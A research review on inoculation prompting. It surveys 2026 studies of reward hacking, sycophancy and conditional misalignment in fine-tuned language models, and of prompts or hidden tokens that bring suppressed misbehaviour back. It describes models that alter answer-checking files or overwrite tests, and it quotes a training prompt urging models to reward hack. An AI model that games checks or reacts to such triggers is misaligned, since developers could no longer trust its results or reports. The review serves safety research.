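Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied it to reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and according to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic later used it in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it served as a backup measure against misbehaviour spreading from one setting to others. Prompts that permitted hacking in general terms worked well in the production setting, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones. This is probably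 because a model in reinforcement learning produces its hacks in response to the prompt, so they must already be reasonably likely under that prompt. In a fixed dataset, somebody else chose the hacks, and a vague prompt may not make them likely.

The prompts in such experiments can be very direct. One used in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists examples of hacks, such as ending a program before the tests can run, and continues with "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". According to the prompt, hacking helps the developers find weak points in their training tasks and counts as good behaviour in this setting.

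Results on reward hacking itself vary widely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model can pass by altering the file that checks its answer. With a prompt describing this loophole, the models used it in nearly 100% of training attempts, but they almost never did once the prompt was removed. However, a model that alters the file in nearly every attempt gets little practice at solving the puzzles.

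In coding tasks described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the protection was much weaker. Models trained with inoculation prompting still hacked 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the test's system prompt. Without any countermeasure, the rate was 50% under the system prompt used in training. Results varied by 10 to 17 percentage points around those averages, so inoculation may have helped substantially in some runs and hardly at all in others.

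In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared inoculation prompting with penalties for hacks that a monitor detects. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding tasks where it could overwrite the tests, and on medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery. In Africa and Holmes's summary, inoculation prompting gave only partial protection. The best methods in the comparison did about as well as training in an environment without the loophole.

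*Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues that inoculation is the wrong tool for stopping reward hacking and should instead be used to prevent a narrow flaw from generalising into a broad one. The insecure-code experiments fit this view, because the sentence prevented the broad misalignment but not the narrow habit. *Countdown-Code* is a counterexample on the test prompts. But if a task rewards cheating and the training prompt allows it, the model will practise cheating, and only the change of prompt keeps it from cheating for users.

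### Describing the judge

A related approach describes the judge's weakness in the prompt and asks for a better judge at test time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on slanted political articles, with each prompt labeling the slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time, the prompt used the label "unbiased", which never appeared in training. The model treated opposing political sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The figure was 82.0% before training on the articles, so the labels undid only part of the harm.

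In a second experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. The labels stated how easily the judge could be swayed. With a label for a judge who can't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

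Inoculation prompting tries to keep the model from associating the flaw with ordinary use. Harris and colleagues instead want the model to learn how its answers should change with the judge, and to extrapolate to a judge not seen in training. As with the verdict tags described earlier, the developer has to supply the label at test time, so the model gets an edited context then as well as in training.

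## Does the flaw come back when the prompt changes?

Inoculation prompting keeps a flaw out of a model's default behaviour by asking for the flaw in the training prompts. The model still trains on the flawed answers, so they become more likely under the edited prompts. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues, reported that some test prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. How much this matters depends on how many other prompts have the same effect.

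In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean bad behaviour that is absent under ordinary prompts but returns under prompts that resemble the training context. They fine-tuned models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, then asked them eight unrelated open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. They discarded incoherent answers and counted each remaining answer as misaligned if GPT-4o rated it below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. The misalignment rates therefore measure broad misbehaviour, such as harmful advice and extreme views, that was not in the training data.

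### Bad examples among good ones

Conditional misalignment can arise without any edit to the prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

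GPT-4o was also trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string. With the same system prompt, it was 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. The model had learned to behave differently in the two contexts, and asking questions without that system prompt tested only one of them.

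Training on good examples afterwards worked better. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt. That is about ten times its rate without the prompt, but still low.

### Which prompts bring it back

GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching, as in the previous section, gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when the questions included a similar remark about preparing a class, even though the remark stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, as did GPT-4o trained on the teaching data (0.3%).

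In a test of ordinary inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with a system prompt calling the assistant malicious. Misaligned answers returned under prompts that merely asked for truthfulness or directness, and especially under one that encouraged the model to be politically incorrect. The rate of misaligned answers reached 31%. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. This shows that training on insecure code still changed the models, but not that inoculation made matters worse, because the comparison lacks models trained on the same code without inoculation.

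Another experiment includes that comparison. Its training data contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers match details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Those 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. The trained models sometimes gave their name as Hitler when a question used that format. For inoculation, the researchers added a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. The table shows how often the models gave that name when asked in the unusual format.

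| System prompt in the test | Models trained with inoculation | Models trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 1% in seven of ten runs | 31% |
| The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| A request to be funny in role-play | 0% to 90%, depending on the run | 69% |

The last two rows exclude one inoculated run, in which the persona appeared even without a system prompt. In the second row, inoculation clearly made the behaviour worse. The third row is harder to interpret, because the request for humour also raised the rate in models without inoculation. A prompt forbidding unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates in inoculated models.

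The effect on broad misalignment was much weaker. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt. Models trained without inoculation gave them 11% of the time without a system prompt. Which prompts brought the trained behavior back also depended on the wording of the inoculation prompt. When that prompt was about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, the persona returned only under the same prompt and close paraphrases.

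### Answers the model could have written itself

In these experiments, the training answers came from a source other than the model being trained. Dubiński and colleagues also used fine-tuning to approximate reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it writes itself. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each answered 6,000 trivia questions under a system prompt requesting obviously wrong answers. The researchers rejected answers containing any word that began with "a", because a model has almost nothing to learn from an unfiltered sample of its own output. Each model then trained under the same system prompt, either on its own answers (on-policy data) or on the other model's (off-policy data).

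With that exact prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 21.6% of the time after off-policy training and 11.6% of the time after on-policy training. After on-policy training, it gave none under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one asking for correct answers. The table lists related experiments.

| Model and training data | Prompt in the test | Off-policy | On-policy |
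|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | Exact | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | Exact | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | Exact | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Similar | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | Similar | 11.6% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's own bad answers may have been milder, which could explain part of the result for code. Without the teaching explanation, its own answers also caused less misalignment there (28.7% compared with 57.7%). But mildness can't explain the result for security advice, where, without the explanation, GPT-4.1's own answers caused more misalignment (76.8% compared with 56.3%).

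Qwen3-32B seems to be an exception, but filtering may be partly responsible. The rule against words beginning with "a" kept only 22% of its answers, so the remaining ones were unusual for the model. Under that rule, its rates were 12.0% on-policy and 12.1% off-policy. Under a different rule, which kept 45% of Qwen's answers but only 17% of GPT-4.1's, the rates were 2.3% on-policy and 11.5% off-policy.

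A finer test ranked answers from five models into five levels, from most to least probable under DeepSeek-V3.1 before training. With inoculation, misalignment under the exact prompt rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable answers to 8.7% at the fourth level, then fell slightly at the fifth. Without inoculation, it was 18% to 25% at every level. Inoculation therefore reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment even under the exact prompt, and did so most when the training answers were probable.

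A reason is suggested by the equation from Wichers and colleagues, in which a model has less to learn if the prompt already elicits the trait. In the earlier coding data, 95% of answers cheat. Suppose the starting model cheats 1% of the time on a test prompt that resembles the training prompt, and half of what the model learns carries over to that test prompt.

| Cheating that the training prompt elicits before training | Left to learn, in log-odds | Cheating under the similar prompt after training |
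|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 30% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 95% | 0 | 1% |

If nothing carries over to the plain request, the model in all three cases cheats on 1% of plain requests and 95% of the time with the training prompt restored. The cases differ only in how often it cheats under the similar prompt. The persona experiment probably resembles the first row, because an untrained model asked to play an unexpected character would rarely choose Hitler. On-policy data come close to the last row. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured broad misalignment rather than the behaviour in the training data.

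Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B, along with Qwen's written reasoning that the user wanted a wrong answer. Misalignment under the exact prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the earlier off-policy experiment. But the rate was 6.3% when they trained on the final answers alone, so about four fifths of the drop had another cause. One experiment also kept only answers of at most eight words, while the other required at least twenty. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, which still gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time.

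### Why the production result looked better

Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues offer four reasons why it worked so well. First, the training was on-policy. When Anthropic instead rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and fine-tuned on them, misalignment persisted, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent. Second, the tests did not restore the inoculation prompt. Third, the production models reasoned in writing throughout. Fourth, the behaviour was reward hacking, which may have weaker links to evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona does.

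The first two reasons have the best support. Leaving out the training prompt also means the production figure and the 11.6% for GPT-4.1 measure different things, so they don't conflict. The evidence on reasoning comes from one model and is open to the objections above.

As evidence for the fourth reason, Dubiński and colleagues cite the order of their results, which were nearly 100% for the persona, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for wrong trivia answers. But the first figure is how often a model named itself Hitler, while the other two are rates of misaligned answers. The persona's rate of misaligned answers reached only 13% under its inoculation prompt, below insecure code and close to trivia. The ordering therefore doesn't support the hypothesis, though it doesn't refute it either, because only 90 of the persona's training examples concerned Hitler.

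### Why an opposite instruction can act as a cue

If every training example has the same system prompt, the data don't show which part of the prompt matters. A model could learn to show the flaw when a prompt requests it, or whenever a prompt mentions the subject. Both rules fit the training examples, but only the second would produce the flaw when a prompt forbids it.

A prompt that forbids unexpected characters can still resemble the training prompt that requests them. Suppose a model represents a prompt with two numbers, one for how much it concerns unexpected characters and one for whether it requests something (1) or forbids it (−1). The training prompt is (3, 1) and its opposite is (3, −1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. A request about something else, (0, 1), has a similarity of only 0.32 to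 the training prompt.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of resemblance inside two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on five sets of bad advice under a prompt calling the assistant malicious. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. They then tested many other system prompts, from requests for bad advice to harmless instructions.

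For each test prompt t, they recorded the hidden state h(q, t), the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes just before it starts to answer question q. They compared it with μ, the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

Q is a set of questions that they did not use to measure the behaviour. They also used a separate model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how similar each test prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with how strongly the prompts brought the behaviour back. A value of 1 means the prompts fall in the same order on both.

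| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

In the second test, the models had learned to write in capitals under a prompt that requested them. Some test prompts forbade capitals but used much the same words as the training prompt, so text similarity would wrongly mark them as strong cues for capitals. This probably explains the negative correlations for text similarity.

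These correlations don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest correlation, which can make the relation look stronger than it is. For capitals, that layer is near the model's output, where the hidden state may largely reflect whether the first word will be in capitals. The layers for misalignment are further from the output, so those results are more informative about cues. They fit the idea that an opposite instruction triggers the behaviour when the model represents it much like the original, but nobody has measured this similarity in the GPT-4.1 models in which opposite prompts brought back the persona.

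### Clean examples under ordinary prompts

One fix is to train the model on examples of the wanted behaviour without the flaw, under prompts that don't request the flaw. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call this stratified inoculation. They tested it on data in which nearly every answer had both a good trait and a bad one, such as accurate financial terminology in reckless advice. The 5% of examples without the bad trait were repeated to make up a quarter of the training data and given varied system prompts, including neutral ones and ones that forbade the flaw. The other examples kept the usual inoculation prompt.

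In all six combinations of model and traits tested, models showed the flaw less often than after ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't request it. On average, they also kept more of the good trait. Training on the three sets of harmful advice also caused less broad misalignment. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the change of prompt matters as well as the extra clean data. But averaged over all the prompts that didn't request it, the flaw was still more common than after training on clean data alone.

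Mislabeling a flawed answer as clean teaches the model that flaw under ordinary prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that such errors substantially increased the flaw under those prompts, while mislabeling clean answers as flawed did little harm. A developer should therefore accept only examples that are clearly clean. The errors in this test were random, whereas a real classifier may keep missing the same subtle kind of flaw.

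The flaw also still appears under the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes restored that prompt after stratified inoculation and got misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the settings where the test was informative. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced the flaw under the inoculation prompt by replacing up to half of the flawed training answers there with clean ones. The flaw declined roughly in line with the share of flawed answers, as expected from imitation. Eliminating it under that prompt would mean removing all the flawed answers, along with whatever was useful in them.

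### Training on the restored prompt

Consistency training instead repairs a model after inoculation, by teaching it to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it in four steps:

1. They asked an inoculated model questions without a system prompt and kept 200 of its answers.
2. In one version, they removed answers that were themselves misaligned, which left about 126.
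3. They put the inoculation prompt back in front of each question.
4. They trained the model for one pass to give its earlier answer despite the restored prompt.

This also edits the context, but in the opposite direction. The response comes from the plain request, and training makes that response more likely when the prompt asks for the flaw.

Before the repair, three models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. After the repair, the rates were close to zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced the problem only partly, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. However, each rate is based on about 40 answers, so a measured zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

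Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions of a harmful persona. For sports advice, no paraphrase or indirect description produced more than 3% misaligned answers. Except for the strongest general request for malice, no prompt produced more than 4% for medical advice or 2% for financial advice. The repair therefore worked for more than the original prompt's exact wording, although all 17 prompts came from known families of cues. The method also copies the model's behaviour without a system prompt, so any remaining misbehaviour could spread to the restored prompt unless a filter catches it.

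### Labels that users can't type

Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt have meanings and associations that other prompts share. An invented word might avoid this overlap, but the developer has to teach the model its meaning first, because a word that means nothing to the model can't explain a flaw.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of text about a special quarantine mode, marked by a new token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They did this during midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with system prompts that placed it in this mode. In tests without the token, 21% of its answers to similar questions were misaligned, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but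 not trained on the quarantine text. On broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%.

An ordinary inoculation prompt did better than the new method on similar questions and about equally well on the broader tests. The new method had no consistent benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model, and it worked less well with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million. Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to a harmless topic also reduced misalignment, so part of the benefit came from having a separate mode, regardless of what the AI did in it.

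Cues other than the token also increased misalignment. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the token with ordinary words for a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation, misalignment rose from 21% to between 38% and 51% on similar questions, and from 17% to between 27% and 37% on the broader tests. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same words had no effect. In a reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded both giving risky advice and following formatting constraints, adding such constraints to the test questions also increased misalignment. The constraints were part of every training prompt, so they had become a cue as well.

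Africa and Holmes avoid some of these cues by using a new token as the entire system prompt, with no English around it. They freeze the model and train only the token's embedding, on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the flaw and one without. They then fine-tune the model with this token as the system prompt, mix in clean examples as in stratified inoculation, and delete the token before release. If a user types the same characters, the model receives ordinary tokens.

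On sports advice, a Qwen model gave 0.1% misaligned answers when the English description of the flaw was typed into the prompt, compared with 32% after stratified inoculation with that description as the label. For sports and financial advice, none of 21 typed prompts made the answers noticeably more dangerous than the original model's. Some prompts still did so for medical advice. This method also produced the weak results on sycophancy and harassment mentioned in the previous section. One of the three models, OLMo, also lost part of the wanted behaviour.

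Deleting the token removes the usual way to trigger the flaw, but the flaw stays in the model. Africa and Holmes ran an automated search that used each model's weights to write a system prompt, and these prompts brought back much of the behaviour in two of the three models. Deleting the token therefore offers less protection when a model's weights are public.

### Testing near the original request

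The same gap can affect relabeling that has nothing to do with misconduct. Suppose a model trains on long harbour descriptions after someone deletes or reverses the word limit in the prompt. It might still obey "under 50 words" in a test but write too much when a user asks for "about 50 words" or mentions length another way. The benchmarks for Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) could miss this because they measure compliance with complete original instructions.

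A better test would add the exact edited context, paraphrases of it, prompts with the opposite meaning and prompts that share only its format. It should also run the same prompts on the starting model and on a model trained without the edit, because a prompt can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to relabeling, as the request for humour did in the persona experiment. Someone who knows how the relabeler rewrote the data can write these prompts fairly easily, but a developer who receives only the finished model would have to guess which contexts to try.
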